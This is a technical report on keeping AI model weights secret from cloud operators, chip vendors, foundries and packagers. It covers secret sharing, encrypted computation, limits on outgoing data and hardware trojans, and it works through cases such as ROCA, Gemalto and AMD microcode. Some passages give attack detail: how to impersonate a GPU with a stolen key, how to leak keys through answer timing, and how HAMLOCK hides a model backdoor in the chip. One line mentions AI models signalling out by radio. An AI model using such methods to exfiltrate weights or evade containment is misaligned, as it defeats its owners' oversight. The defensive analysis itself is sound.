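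Tramèr and Boneh write that Slalom "does not try to hide the model weights from the untrusted processor". They designed it for a server that already has the model and a user who wants private, correct answers. An owner who runs a model in a rented data centre needs to hide the weights from that processor.

Slalom was 6 to 20 times faster than running everything in the enclave when it only checked the results, and 4 to 11 times faster when it also hid the inputs. The second range excludes the work of computing rW in advance, which the enclave must repeat for every input because each mask can be used only once. The networks tested were small image classifiers. The attention layers of a large language model also multiply pairs of matrices that both depend on the input. Freivalds' check still works for those products, but the enclave can't prepare their unmasking values in advance in the same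 way.

Masking the weights in the same way as the inputs would save the enclave no work. The GPU would receive W + R and return xW + xR, and the enclave would have to subtract xR. Because xR depends on the new input, the enclave can't calculate it beforehand, and calculating it afterwards takes as much work as the original layer.

### Dividing the weights between vendors

A second accelerator could calculate xR. The owner would give W + R to one vendor's chip and R to another's, then subtract the second result from the first. With the weight of 7 and a mask of 60, the first chip receives 67 and the second receives 60. Each number looks random by itself. This technique is called secret sharing, and each number is a share.

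Hiding W from each chip isn't enough if the chips have access to the inputs and outputs of every layer. For an n × n matrix, n linearly independent inputs and their outputs are enough to calculate the matrix exactly. The inputs therefore need to be secret too, which means the chips have to multiply numbers that are hidden from both chips.

The usual method uses a random vector a and a random matrix B. Each chip holds one share of a, one of B and one of the product aB. The chips reveal two masked values to each other, e = x − a and F = W − B, and use the identity

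xW = eF + eB + aF + aB

Each chip has e and F, so it can compute its share of every term on its own. The masked values reveal nothing about x or W, because a and B are random. But each input needs a new a, so someone has to prepare a new aB each time. If the owner does this, they need nearly as much trusted computing power as they would to run the layers. The chips can instead prepare aB together, but this requires further cryptography with more overhead.

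The chips must also exchange data, which takes bandwidth and time. Suppose a language model has 80 layers, each with four multiplications by a weight matrix, and each layer's masked inputs come to 50,000 numbers of 8 bytes. (These figures are invented but plausible for a large model.) Each chip would send 50,000 × 8 × 80 bytes, or 32 megabytes, for every token (a word or part of one). It would also wait for the other chip 320 times. This would add 3.2 milliseconds per token if the chips were in one building and each exchange took 10 microseconds, or 3.2 seconds if they were in distant data centres and each exchange took 10 milliseconds. Attention and the nonlinear steps would need more exchanges.

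Security depends on the two vendors not colluding. TSMC fabricates the leading accelerators of both NVIDIA and AMD, so a pair of their chips would protect the weights better from a dishonest designer than from a dishonest foundry. The foundry would still have to alter both designs and combine the two leaked shares.

Using several vendors without dividing the weights increases the risk of a leak. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon, Google and NVIDIA chips, and elsiejang1 comments in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. Suppose each of three vendors has an independent 2 per cent chance of being compromised, again an invented figure. If each vendor's chips hold a full copy of the weights, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. If the attacker needs shares from all three, it is 0.02³,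 or 8 in a million. If the vendors shared a foundry, their risks would not be independent, and the second figure would be far too low.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption needs only one chip and no promise that vendors won't collude. In some schemes, multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, and raising a ciphertext to the power x multiplies its number by x. Take encrypted weights of 3 and 4 and plaintext inputs of 5 and 2:

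Enc(3)^5 × Enc(4)^2 = Enc(3 × 5 + 4 × 2) = Enc(23)

The chip has computed one output of a layer while both weights stayed encrypted. That output is also encrypted, so in the next layer the chip has to multiply encrypted inputs by encrypted weights and apply nonlinear functions to encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic schemes allow this, but each operation takes much more computation. Somebody with the key also has to decrypt every answer, and that key must never reach the accelerator.

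Tramèr and Boneh compared the speed of several approaches in 2018. SafetyNets uses cryptographic proofs to show that a result is correct. Gazelle uses homomorphic encryption, among other techniques, to hide the user's input. In the table, the baseline is running the network entirely inside SGX, which is set to 1.

| Approach | Detects wrong results | Hides inputs from the server | Hides weights from the server | Relative speed |
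|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected GPU | No | No | No | At least 50 |
| Slalom | Yes | Yes, with preparation | No | 4 to 20 |
| Everything in SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| SafetyNets | Yes | No | No | At most 1/200 |
| Gazelle | No | Yes, with preparation | No | At most 1/1,000 |

Gazelle was therefore at least 50,000 times slower than the unprotected GPU, and it still left the weights visible to the server. The only approach in the table that hides the weights requires users to trust Intel's die. The measurements are old and used small networks, and both the cryptography and the hardware have changed since, so the ratios don't give the slowdown for a large language model in 2026.

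### Limits on outgoing data

Confinement lets the die read the weights but is meant to stop it from sending them anywhere. It relies on the size of the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) assumes that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. By comparison, a typical answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes.

The report from RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels for AI developers. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories, is drafting a standard for the highest level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), proposes keeping the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves". These are groups of machines in one building, unlike the enclave inside an Intel CPU. Hardware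 on the outgoing link would limit the data rate even if monitoring missed an attack. The draft does not set the rate, and it states that the method assumes a model much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

Suppose the limit is 100 kilobytes per second, enough for about 25,000 tokens of text at four bytes each. An attacker who used the whole link to copy one terabyte would need

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^5 bytes per second = 10^7 seconds

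or about 116 days. A 32-byte key would take 0.32 milliseconds. If the attacker already holds the encrypted weights, the key is all that has to leave.

In the H100 example, the data-centre operator can copy the encrypted file from the disks, so a trojan in the CPU would only have to leak the model key. The operator can also record the encrypted traffic between CPU and GPU, in which case a trojan in the GPU could leak the session key. An SL5 facility keeps outsiders away from its machines and cables, but its ciphertext may still travel. Thiergart and colleagues require large transfers between Weight Enclaves to go on encrypted physical media, and somebody could copy a drive in transit.

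Lowering the limit doesn't solve this. To make 256 bits take a year, the link could carry only one bit every 34 hours. Using more keys doesn't help much. If the owner encrypted each megabyte under its own random key, a terabyte would need a million keys. Together they would take up 32 megabytes, which would leave in a little over five minutes. A trojan could also send a key slowly without exceeding any limit, for example by using 256 answers and slightly delaying those that stand for a 1.

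A limit on outgoing data therefore helps only if the ciphertext is also strictly controlled. Fresh keys for each session also help, because a leaked session key decrypts only that session's traffic. Re-encrypting a stored file under a new key protects new copies, but not a copy an attacker already has.

Data can also leave a system by radio. For systems that process the most sensitive models, Thiergart and colleagues require metal-shielded racks that weaken radio signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. They mention spies who listen for stray emissions and AI models that might deliberately signal by radio, but the shielding would also hinder a trojan with a transmitter.

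### What RAND and the SL5 Task Force ask of suppliers

RAND recommends hardware that decrypts the weights for processing and never lets the decrypted weights leave. SecurityWeek cites this as a measure that could take five years to put in place. Such hardware helps against operators and thieves, but not against a dishonest foundry.

Thiergart and colleagues address the foundry directly. They write that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms". Their requirements cover several stages of a chip's life:

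- Buyers put security features into contracts before tapeout, while the design can still change.
- Chip companies use anti-tamper measures during design, manufacturing and integration.
- Contracts pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and buyers also investigate suppliers further up the chain.
- Buyers test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. They check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.
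- Buyers inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards.

The sample tests can show that a protection is missing or broken, but a chip with a dormant trojan would pass all three. The draft also calls identity keys embedded during manufacturing an "unforgeable identity". That is too strong for an injected key, which someone at the factory may have copied.

The draft's rules for links between buildings come closest to avoiding reliance on any single device. They require each link to have at least two network encryptors in series, from different suppliers. The second encrypts any plaintext that the first leaks onto its outgoing line, and if the second is faulty, it has only ciphertext to leak. Accelerators can't be stacked like this because each one needs the unencrypted weights to compute. For critical components in general, the draft calls for several suppliers "where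 feasible" and other safeguards where the market offers too few.

Private companies also lack some options that defence agencies have. The US Trusted Foundry program is available only to those working on government contracts, though Thiergart and colleagues suggest that it could be useful for some components if the government cooperates. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues say that defending against highly capable states could require compartmentalized supply chains, and that some measures might need government support and years of preparation. A trusted foundry might be able to make a root of trust or a network encryptor on an older process, but the accelerator itself would still have to come from one of the few foundries advanced enough to build it.

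## Can a foundry or packager subvert the chip unnoticed?

A dishonest foundry could weaken the random number generator that the chip uses to make its keys, then work out the keys. It wouldn't need to add a hidden circuit that sends the weights out of the data centre. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed how a foundry could weaken the generator without adding any transistors or wires.

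### A generator with 32 random bits

Foundries add small amounts of impurities, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. Dopants are either n-type or p-type, and the wrong type in part of a transistor can leave it permanently on or off. Becker and colleagues used this to make flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit, always output 1 or always output 0. They changed the dopants in four of the 32 transistors in each flip-flop, without changing the shape of any wire or transistor.

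Their target was a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. In this design, a noisy circuit supplies the randomness for two 128-bit registers, K and c, and the generator encrypts c under K to produce each output:

r = AES_K(c)

The trojan fixes all 128 bits of K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker chose. The output then depends on only n random bits, so it can take at most 2^n values instead of 2^128. The outputs still look random, because AES turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs. With n = 32, the generator passed a standard suite of statistical tests from NIST, the US standards institute.

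In a 2014 extended version of their paper, Becker and colleagues also explain how the trojan passes the generator's self-test. At each start, the self-test feeds the generator a known input and compares a 32-bit checksum of four outputs with the expected value. The attacker can simulate the trojan with different constants until one set gives the right checksum, which takes a few billion tries. The self-test still catches ordinary manufacturing defects, so it appears to work normally. Intel had left out other test ports because an attacker could misuse them, so a trojan that passes the self-test also passes the factory's functional test.

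Suppose a root of trust uses this generator to create a 128-bit UDS. The secret never leaves the chip, but the foundry can find it as follows:

1. It gets the chip's public key from the device certificate.
2. It picks one of the 2^32 possible settings of the free bits and calculates the generator's output.
3. It derives an identity key pair from that output, in the same way as the chip.
4. It compares the public key with the one in the certificate, and tries the next setting if they differ.

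There are 4,294,967,296 settings, so trying a billion a second takes at most 4.3 seconds. Deriving a public key takes longer than an AES encryption, but even at a million a second the search would end within 72 minutes. A data-centre operator watching the traffic would see nothing suspicious, because the foundry needs only the public key, which the chip is supposed to send out. Graphcore's design has this weakness, as does any other that relies on the chip's own generator.

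The foundry can also recover session keys if the same generator supplies the accelerator's private value in a Diffie-Hellman exchange. It can search for that value, then decrypt any recording of the session. This would work even against a chip with an injected identity key.

With a small n, chips start to share secrets, which is a drawback for the attacker. The table assumes that every chip has the same trojan and takes its UDS from a single output.

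| Random bits (n) | Longest search at a billion a second | Expected pairs of chips with the same UDS, per million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 seconds | 116 |
| 48 | 3.3 days | 0.002 |
| 64 | 585 years | Practically none |
| 128 (no trojan) | About 10^22 years | Practically none |

A CA that compared all the public keys it signed would therefore notice n = 32 in a popular product, even though the statistical tests don't detect it. It would probably miss n = 48, which a hundred machines could search in under an hour. Longer secrets make the attack harder. A 256-bit UDS takes two outputs, and if the generator collects new randomness between them, the number of unknown bits doubles. With n = 32, the search would then take up to 585 years on one machine, or about three weeks on 10,000.

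Becker and colleagues studied the trojan in layouts and simulations, and nobody has reported it in an Intel product. They thought the hardest part in practice would probably be reverse-engineering the design and learning how the vendor tests it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*, Intel called the theory "highly speculative" and said it strictly controls access to its factories and designs. Cryptography Research, which Intel had hired to evaluate the generator a year earlier, had found no evidence of a trojan. But Intel's reply is less reassuring for a company that sends its layouts to somebody else's factory. If the chip contains an open-source root of trust such as Caliptra, the foundry can read the design of that part without reverse-engineering it.

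### Leaking a key through the power supply

A trojan can also leak a key while the crypto engine is using it. Becker and colleagues changed the doping in two gates of an AES circuit built to resist attacks based on power measurements. The circuit still computed the same results, but the altered gates now used almost twice as much energy for one combination of inputs. An attacker who knew where those gates were could recover the key from simulated power measurements. For someone who didn't know, common attacks worked no better than on the original circuit, so a security laboratory might well approve the chip.

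*Side-Channel Trojan Insertion* (2021) describes a foundry attacker who adds circuits instead of changing dopants. The attacker has only the finished layout, but can recognise an AES core because its structure is often very regular. The attacker then adds the trojan using a feature of chip-design software meant for late corrections to a finished layout.

*Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021) tested this method on a fabricated chip. Adding four trojans took less than two hours, and the attack recovered the key from the power use of all 25 samples. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, since real chips vary and real measurements contain noise. But the test chip was small, while an accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units drawing power at the same time. The foundry would also need an accomplice near the board or some way to measure the power remotely.

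A trojan placed after the crypto engine could read the plaintext weights, but getting them out would take far longer than leaking a key. An attacker may find it easier to disable a protection on the die and let ordinary software copy the weights.

### The A2 trojan

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, built a trojan that does this on a general-purpose processor. They placed it in the empty space in the finished layout of the OR1200, an open-source design. The trojan connects a small capacitor to a wire that rarely switches between 0 and 1 in normal use. Each switch adds a little charge, which leaks away within microseconds. If a specially written program makes the wire switch about a dozen times in quick succession, the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold and the trojan flips the bit that separates ordinary programs from the operating system. The program then has full control of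 the processor.

The trojan can be as small as one added gate, while an all-digital version needed 91 standard cells (ready-made blocks for building digital circuits). It took up less than 0.08 per cent of the area of the fabricated 65-nanometre chip. It worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs set it off. It used at most about half a microwatt, while the processor used around 20 milliwatts when running programs. Tests at the digital level would miss it because they treat every wire as 0 or 1 and leave out gradual changes in charge.

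To place the trojan, a foundry has to know which wire and which bit to use. Yang and colleagues explain that the foundry could find them by using standard tools to turn the layout back into a circuit diagram, then simulating the circuit. They add that a public specification makes this easier.

On an H100, a comparable target might be the firewall that keeps the host out of protected GPU memory. If the operator could switch it off on command, ordinary software could copy the plaintext weights. Nobody has published such an attack, and finding the right bit in a closed design with billions of transistors would be much harder than in the OR1200.

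### HAMLOCK

Trojans can also corrupt a model's answers. A backdoored image classifier might work normally until it sees a small red square, then label the image as whatever the attacker chose. Scanners can often find such backdoors in the weights. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) evades the scanners by putting half of the backdoor in the chip.

The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when the red square appears. By itself, the model still classifies the image correctly, so two scanners for tampered models failed to detect any of the altered models. On the altered chip, one small circuit checks a few bits of those values, and another raises the score of the attacker's chosen class. The one-neuron version succeeded on every image with the red square, and the three-neuron version on 93 to 100 per cent.

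Amgain and colleagues estimated the cost in area and power for accelerators built for three networks:

| Version | Added area | Added power, VGG-16 | Added power, LeNet and ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | At most 0.08% | 1.14% | About 0.02% |
| Three neurons | At most 0.1% | 3.4% | Below 0.05% |

They call the trojan practically impossible to detect, but they didn't test this on hardware. A tester with a clean chip for comparison might notice the extra 3.4 per cent of power. But the added circuit has a fixed size, so its share of the power would be smaller on a larger accelerator.

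Encryption offers some protection against HAMLOCK, because the attack requires the chip's manufacturer to know the model's weights and change them. Both are much harder if the owner sends their own weights encrypted and checks a hash of what the accelerator loaded. But if the owner started from somebody else's model, it might already contain the altered neurons.

Amgain and colleagues study custom chips for phones, cars and similar devices, and exclude commercial GPUs. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, co-author Swarup Bhunia says he expects the trigger to carry over to large language models on custom chips, but describes this as ongoing work.

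### Looking for altered transistors

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that a microscope can distinguish the two types of doping, which Becker and colleagues had assumed couldn't be done reliably in a large chip. Sugawara's team polished a 180-nanometre test chip down to the metal contacts that touch the silicon and scanned it with an electron microscope. The beam charges the surface, and the charge drains away faster through some combinations of doping than others, so the contacts differ in brightness. The chip's designers had used the same doping trick to hide a circuit's function, though the chip wasn't a copy of the Intel-style generator.

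This method requires imaging one extra layer, and distinguishing every combination of doping can take up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that an AES core of 15,000 gates would need 77 images at the lower magnification, or about five per thousand gates, and expected this to scale to newer processes. At that rate, one layer of a root of trust the size of Caliptra, with 1.6 million gates, would need about 8,300 images. A chip with 320 billion transistors, at four per gate, would need about 410 million, which would take 13 years at one image a second, not counting any extra images for doping. A laboratory could therefore inspect the whole root of trust but would struggle to inspect the whole accelerator.

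The best evidence on newer chips comes from a 2023 study by Endres Puschner and colleagues, described in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The team photographed four chips and used software to compare the images with the layouts, one standard cell at a time. They couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so they made 40 changes to the layouts instead, and the comparison detected 37 of them.

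| Chip | Result |
|---|---|
| 90 nm | All changes found |
| 65 nm | All changes found |
| 40 nm | All changes found |
| 28 nm | Three changes missed |

The software also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000. At that rate, a root of trust with 1.6 million gates would produce roughly 530 false alarms, which a few people could check by hand, but the whole accelerator in the example above would produce around 27 million. The method compares the shapes of cells, so it might also miss a doping change that leaves the shapes intact.

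All three misses were on the most advanced chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. Puschner's team expected a clean room and better software to help, but current accelerators have much smaller features than that chip. An article in the failure-analysis magazine EDFA (2025) describes a way to strip whole 10-nanometre chips from the back, which exposes the transistors before the wiring. It also reveals the doping of the wells, the large regions in which the transistors sit. The method is promising, but the trojan changes smaller regions inside the transistors. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) still has to address a basic problem with this kind of imaging, the contamination of samples as they move through air to the microscope.

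### From samples to every chip

Microscopy destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. This is enough if the foundry put the trojan in the masks for every wafer, because one careful inspection might then find it. But a foundry could make some wafers with a different doping mask. If it altered 1 per cent of the chips, a random sample of ten would include an altered one only about 10 per cent of the time:

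1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

Reaching 95 per cent would take about 300 chips. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 each, the buyer would destroy $9 million worth of accelerators and would still have to find the trojan in the altered ones.

Testing every chip requires a method that leaves it intact. Testers can compare a chip's power use or timing with that of a reference chip, but they first have to know that the reference is free of trojans. Becker and colleagues report that such comparisons typically miss trojans smaller than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the design. If the same proportion holds for a chip with 320 billion transistors, a trojan with tens of millions of transistors, more than in all of Caliptra, could escape detection. The method may work better if testers can measure the root of trust separately.

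### What a packager can do

A packager receives dies with their transistors already in place, so it can't carry out doping attacks. It could instead tamper with the parts around the compute die or the wires that join them. TSMC both fabricates and packages many of the leading accelerators, so it has both sets of opportunities on those chips.

A packager could swap a die. Becker and colleagues mention VisionTech, a chip broker that faced charges in 2010 for selling counterfeit chips, many of them for systems such as train brakes and fighter-jet radar. Copying a leading accelerator's compute die would be far harder than faking those chips. An HBM stack is an easier target because it includes a logic die that handles all the memory traffic. On the H100, that traffic is plaintext. The GPU could still have its genuine identity key and firmware, so attestation might not reveal the change.

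If the packager replaces a compute die that received its identity at wafer test, the original die would keep that identity and the replacement would have no certificate. If provisioning comes after packaging, the vendor could certify the replacement by mistake, unless the die has to prove its origin in some other way.

The packager could also add a small component that taps the wires between dies. Some packages contain several chiplets, small dies that may come from different companies and that share wiring and memory. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes how a malicious chiplet can read the others' traffic, impersonate them, change messages or send them to the wrong place. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) considers a chiplet that learns about its neighbour through physical side effects, without reading its messages.

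Memory encryption helps much more against packagers than against foundries, because a tap or a compromised memory stack would get only ciphertext. The vendors' reason for leaving HBM unencrypted doesn't apply to a packager, which has access to the wires before the package is closed. But a tap would need a way to get its data out, and adding a transmitter would make the tap easier to find.

A genuine die might be able to detect tampering elsewhere in its package. *ChipletQuake* (2025) uses circuits on one die to measure the impedance of the shared power network, which changes when somebody modifies a neighbouring die or the interposer, the layer of wiring that connects the dies. In tests with FPGA-based chiplets, it detected both a hardware trojan and a tampered interposer. The method is non-destructive, so a vendor could in principle check every unit, but the result is reliable only if nobody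 has tampered with the measuring die. An X-ray of the finished package might also reveal added components, which are much bigger than transistors.

### Hiding the design from the foundry

Designers can also make it harder for a foundry to work out what to alter in the chip. In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted facility adds the upper layers. The untrusted foundry has all the gates but only some of the connections, so it may not know which flip-flops belong to the random number generator. The trusted facility can use older equipment because the upper wires are wider.

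An attacker can still guess many of the missing connections, because layout software puts connected gates close together to keep the wires short. In a proximity attack, the attacker pairs loose ends that are near each other, and can improve the guesses by rejecting any that would make a signal too slow or create a loop. Designers can respond by spreading gates out or moving more connections to the upper layers, but this makes the chip slower or larger. Even then, regular blocks such as AES may be recognisable.

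Logic locking hides part of the function instead. The designer adds gates that depend on a secret locking key, and somebody loads the key into the chip after fabrication. Without the right key, the circuit gives wrong results. Take a gate that should compute a AND b, locked with two key bits:

y = (a ⊕ k₁) AND (b ⊕ k₂)

The correct key is 00. An attacker who has the layout can buy a working chip and test it with a = 1 and b = 1. The output is 1, which is possible only if both key bits are 0, so this one test rules out the other three keys. For larger circuits, an attacker can use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver finds an input for which some of the remaining keys produce different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the working chip, and the solver discards every key that gives the wrong output. Repeating this can recover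 a long key without trying every possibility. With newer locking schemes, each test rules out very few keys, but these schemes often change so little of the circuit's behaviour that an attacker can find and remove the added gates.

The attack is harder if the working chip gives no access to the locked block's inputs and outputs, and a root of trust should give none. But the locking key is one more secret to provision, and a trojan that survived fabrication could leak it. Neither method has an obvious advantage for an open-source root of trust, because the foundry can compare the partial layout with the published design. None of the accelerators described so far is known to use either method.

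### Remaining protection and confirmed cases

The table gives the protection that an owner or vendor would still have if the foundry or packager had already made the change.

| Change to the chip | Protection that remains | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened random number generator | Random data from another party, mixed into the keys | Session keys need fresh outside randomness too |
| Key leak through power use | Tight control over the board and its power supply | A renter depends on the operator for this |
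| Access control that fails on command | Control over all software that can reach the chip | The operator runs some of that software |
| HAMLOCK-style corruption | The owner's own weights, checked by hash, and recomputing some answers elsewhere | A model that was poisoned before the owner got it |
| Direct copying of weights on the die | Limits on outgoing data | Keys are small enough to get through |
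| Tap or false memory stack in the package | Encryption and authentication tags on the compute die | H100-class HBM holds plaintext |

No published evidence confirms a foundry or packaging trojan in a commercial AI accelerator. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that all the examples came from academia and that nobody had found a "real" hardware trojan. In 2025 Amgain and colleagues cited reports of backdoors in the silicon of military-grade FPGAs and secure-boot modules, but acknowledged that incidents in deep-learning accelerators were not widespread. Finding a backdoor in a chip doesn't show that the foundry put it there, since the designer may have included it as a test feature. China's accusation about the H20 concerned the designer, not the foundry.

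The lack of known cases is reassuring about crude trojans in large numbers of chips, because customers or rival laboratories would have had a fair chance of noticing them. It is weak evidence against a doping change that affects only a few thousand transistors, or only 1 per cent of the chips, because hardly anyone has looked for one in a current accelerator.

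## How device keys have escaped, and what a leak exposes

Key leaks are better documented than foundry trojans, though the best-known cases involve chips other than AI accelerators. The damage depends on which key leaked and what else the design derives from it.

### What an attacker can do with each key

Suppose a data-centre operator gets hold of the identity key of a single H100. It could then collect a laboratory's weights as follows:

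1. The operator connects a program to the laboratory's virtual machine in place of a GPU.
2. The virtual machine sends a random number. The program creates an attestation key, certifies it with the stolen identity key, and signs a report containing the number and the hashes of genuine firmware. It can copy those hashes from any real H100.
3. The virtual machine follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root and finds nothing wrong.
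4. The virtual machine and the program agree on a session key.
5. The virtual machine encrypts the weights under that key and sends them.

An operator with a leaked key doesn't need the chip it came from, and can use the key in any number of machines until NVIDIA revokes the key's certificate. There may be no person involved to notice anything odd. For example, Unmitigated Risk describes an NVIDIA reference design in which a key broker releases model keys once attestation succeeds.

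The stolen identity key doesn't decrypt recordings of memory traffic if the chip picks a random memory key at each start. enclaive's *Keys and Key Management* describes this arrangement for Intel's TDX, a TEE for whole virtual machines. The processor's random number generator makes the key, and the processor loses it at reset. Another design might calculate the key from the fuses:

memory key = KDF(fused secret ‖ start counter)

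The counter changes the key each time, but the counter isn't secret, so anyone who later learned the fused secret could try the counter values in turn and decrypt every recording of that chip's memory. Mixing in random bits that never leave the die would prevent this.

To read encrypted data after a restart, such as checkpoints stored on a disk, an accelerator needs a key it can rebuild, usually from its fused secret, rather than a fresh one. Encrypting data under such a key is called sealing. A leak of the fused secret exposes everything the chip has sealed, however old.

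Extraction is much cheaper per chip when a batch shares one secret. Suppose extracting a secret from one die costs $300,000, an invented figure. If 10,000 chips each have their own secret, extracting them all costs $3 billion. If they share one, it costs $30 per chip. To stop fakes, the vendor would also have to revoke the shared secret, cutting off thousands of genuine devices.

| What leaks | Sessions recorded earlier | Later sessions | Reach |
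|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's identity key | Safe if each used a fresh key exchange | Attacker can pose as the chip | One identity, usable anywhere |
| A fused secret behind the identity and memory keys | Memory recordings are readable | Attacker can pose as the chip and read its memory traffic | One chip |
| A secret shared by a batch | Depends on what the chips derive from it | Attacker can pose as any chip whose identity depends on it | The batch |
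| A CA's signing key | Safe | Attacker can certify fakes | Everyone who accepts that CA |
| A firmware signing key | Safe unless the new firmware can reach old secrets | Attacker can run their own firmware on real chips | Every chip that accepts the key |

### Why recorded sessions usually stay secret

In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the virtual machine picks a random number a and the accelerator picks a random number b. They send each other g^a and g^b, where g is a public constant, and both calculate

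K = (g^b)^a = (g^a)^b

Both sides derive the session keys from K and erase a and b. The identity key only helps prove who sent g^b. Somebody who steals it a year later can forge new proofs but has no practical way to calculate K from a recording of g^a and g^b. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy.

This protection depends on a and b being unpredictable and on the chip erasing them. It fails if the random number generator is weakened, or if an attacker breaks into the chip and reads K before the session ends. A large quantum computer could also calculate a from g^a, which would make old recordings readable.

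Some designs leave out the key exchange. The owner picks a session key and encrypts it with the chip's long-term public key, which takes fewer steps. But if the chip's private key leaks, an attacker can use it to decrypt any recorded session with that chip, from before or after the leak.

Forward secrecy also protects only the traffic, not the encrypted weights file on the operator's disks. If the operator can impersonate the CPU even once, the laboratory will send the operator the model key, which decrypts that file.

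### Custody: the SIM keys at Gemalto

In February 2015 The Intercept reported, based on documents from Edward Snowden, that American and British intelligence agencies had broken into the network of Gemalto, which made about two billion SIM cards a year. Each card contains a secret key, and the phone network needs a copy to recognise the card. Gemalto therefore generated the keys, wrote them into the cards and sent lists of them to network operators. According to The Intercept, the agencies searched for these lists in the email and file transfers of people who handled the keys.

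SIM-based call encryption lacks forward secrecy. The network sends the phone a random number in plaintext, and both sides compute the call's encryption key from that number and the SIM key. Someone with a stolen SIM key can therefore decrypt calls recorded before the theft.

Gemalto published its response six days after the report. It said that the two agencies had probably carried out an operation, but that the intrusions it detected in 2010 and 2011 reached only its office networks and couldn't have led to a massive theft of keys. It also said that it was already using a secure transfer system with most customers by 2010, and that stolen keys would expose only calls on second-generation networks. Six days is a short time to investigate intrusions more than three years old, and copying a list of keys leaves no trace on the cards. The number of stolen keys is still disputed.

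An accelerator vendor is in a better position than Gemalto. A SIM key works only if the network operator also has a copy, but a device identity key has a public half, so the vendor can certify that half and delete its own copy of the private half. The Gemalto case matters most for vendors that inject keys and either keep records of them or send secrets between sites, because a thief would probably steal the file of keys rather than attack the chips.

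### Generation: the ROCA flaw

On-die key generation leaves no file to steal, but the chip may generate its keys badly. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues described a flaw, known as ROCA, in a software library on security chips from the German company Infineon. The library generated RSA keys. An RSA private key consists of two large primes, and the public key contains their product. To find primes quickly, the library only considered numbers of the form

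p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a fixed product of small primes, and only k and a vary. If M were 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a large prime could leave 48 different remainders when divided by M, but powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them. The real M was the product of many more primes, up to 126 for a 2,048-bit key, so the library could produce only a tiny fraction of the possible primes.

The product of two such primes has the same pattern, so anyone could recognise a weak key from its public half almost instantly. An attacker could then use a known method to find the primes. Nemec and colleagues estimated that this would take about 140 processor-years in the worst case for a 2,048-bit key. The work can be split across thousands of rented processors running at once, and they put the price at $20,000 to $40,000.

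The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, whose certificates Estonia suspended in November 2017, and trusted platform modules in many laptops. Fixing it required new firmware and new keys, or a new device if the firmware couldn't be changed. Infineon's chips had passed formal security certification despite the flaw.

Accelerator identity keys normally use elliptic curves, where the private key is a random number, so this particular mistake can't recur there. But every unit of a chip model uses the same key-generation circuit or library, so a mistake in it would affect them all. A customer who never sees private keys might have few ways to notice.

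### Signing: AMD's microcode and PKfail

A vendor can lose control of what its chips run even if its signing key never leaks. AMD's processors contain microcode, low-level instructions that AMD can patch after sale, and the processor checks AMD's signature on each patch. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google researchers who found that this check hashed both AMD's public key and the patch with AES-CMAC, a function unsuitable for that purpose.

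Apart from a small change at the last block, CMAC processes a message block by block like this:

c_i = AES_k(c_{i−1} ⊕ m_i)

Here m_i is a block of the message, c_i is the running result, and k is a secret key. Anyone who knows k can also run AES backwards. Suppose the genuine patch gives the running result t after block j. A forger can write anything in the earlier blocks and then choose

m_j = AES_k⁻¹(t) ⊕ c_{j−1}

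The running result after block j is again t. If the remaining blocks stay the same, so does the final hash, and AMD's signature is valid for the forged patch. A proper hash function has no key and no comparable way to construct a matching input.

Every processor needs the key k to check patches, so extracting it from one chip could expose it for all of them. The researchers extracted it from an old Zen 1 processor and recognised it as the example key in a NIST publication. AMD kept using it until at least the Zen 4 generation. The key also let the researchers make public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's own.

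An attacker needs administrator rights on the host to exploit the flaw, according to the advisory text reproduced by Openwall (2025), and a cloud operator has those rights. AMD acknowledges that malicious microcode could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a confidential virtual machine. Google reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024, and the two companies disclosed it 131 days later. AMD replaced the hash function and added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors in April 2025. The complete fix requires a firmware upgrade from the computer's manufacturer, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161*, but a tenant can use attestation to check whether a machine has the fix.

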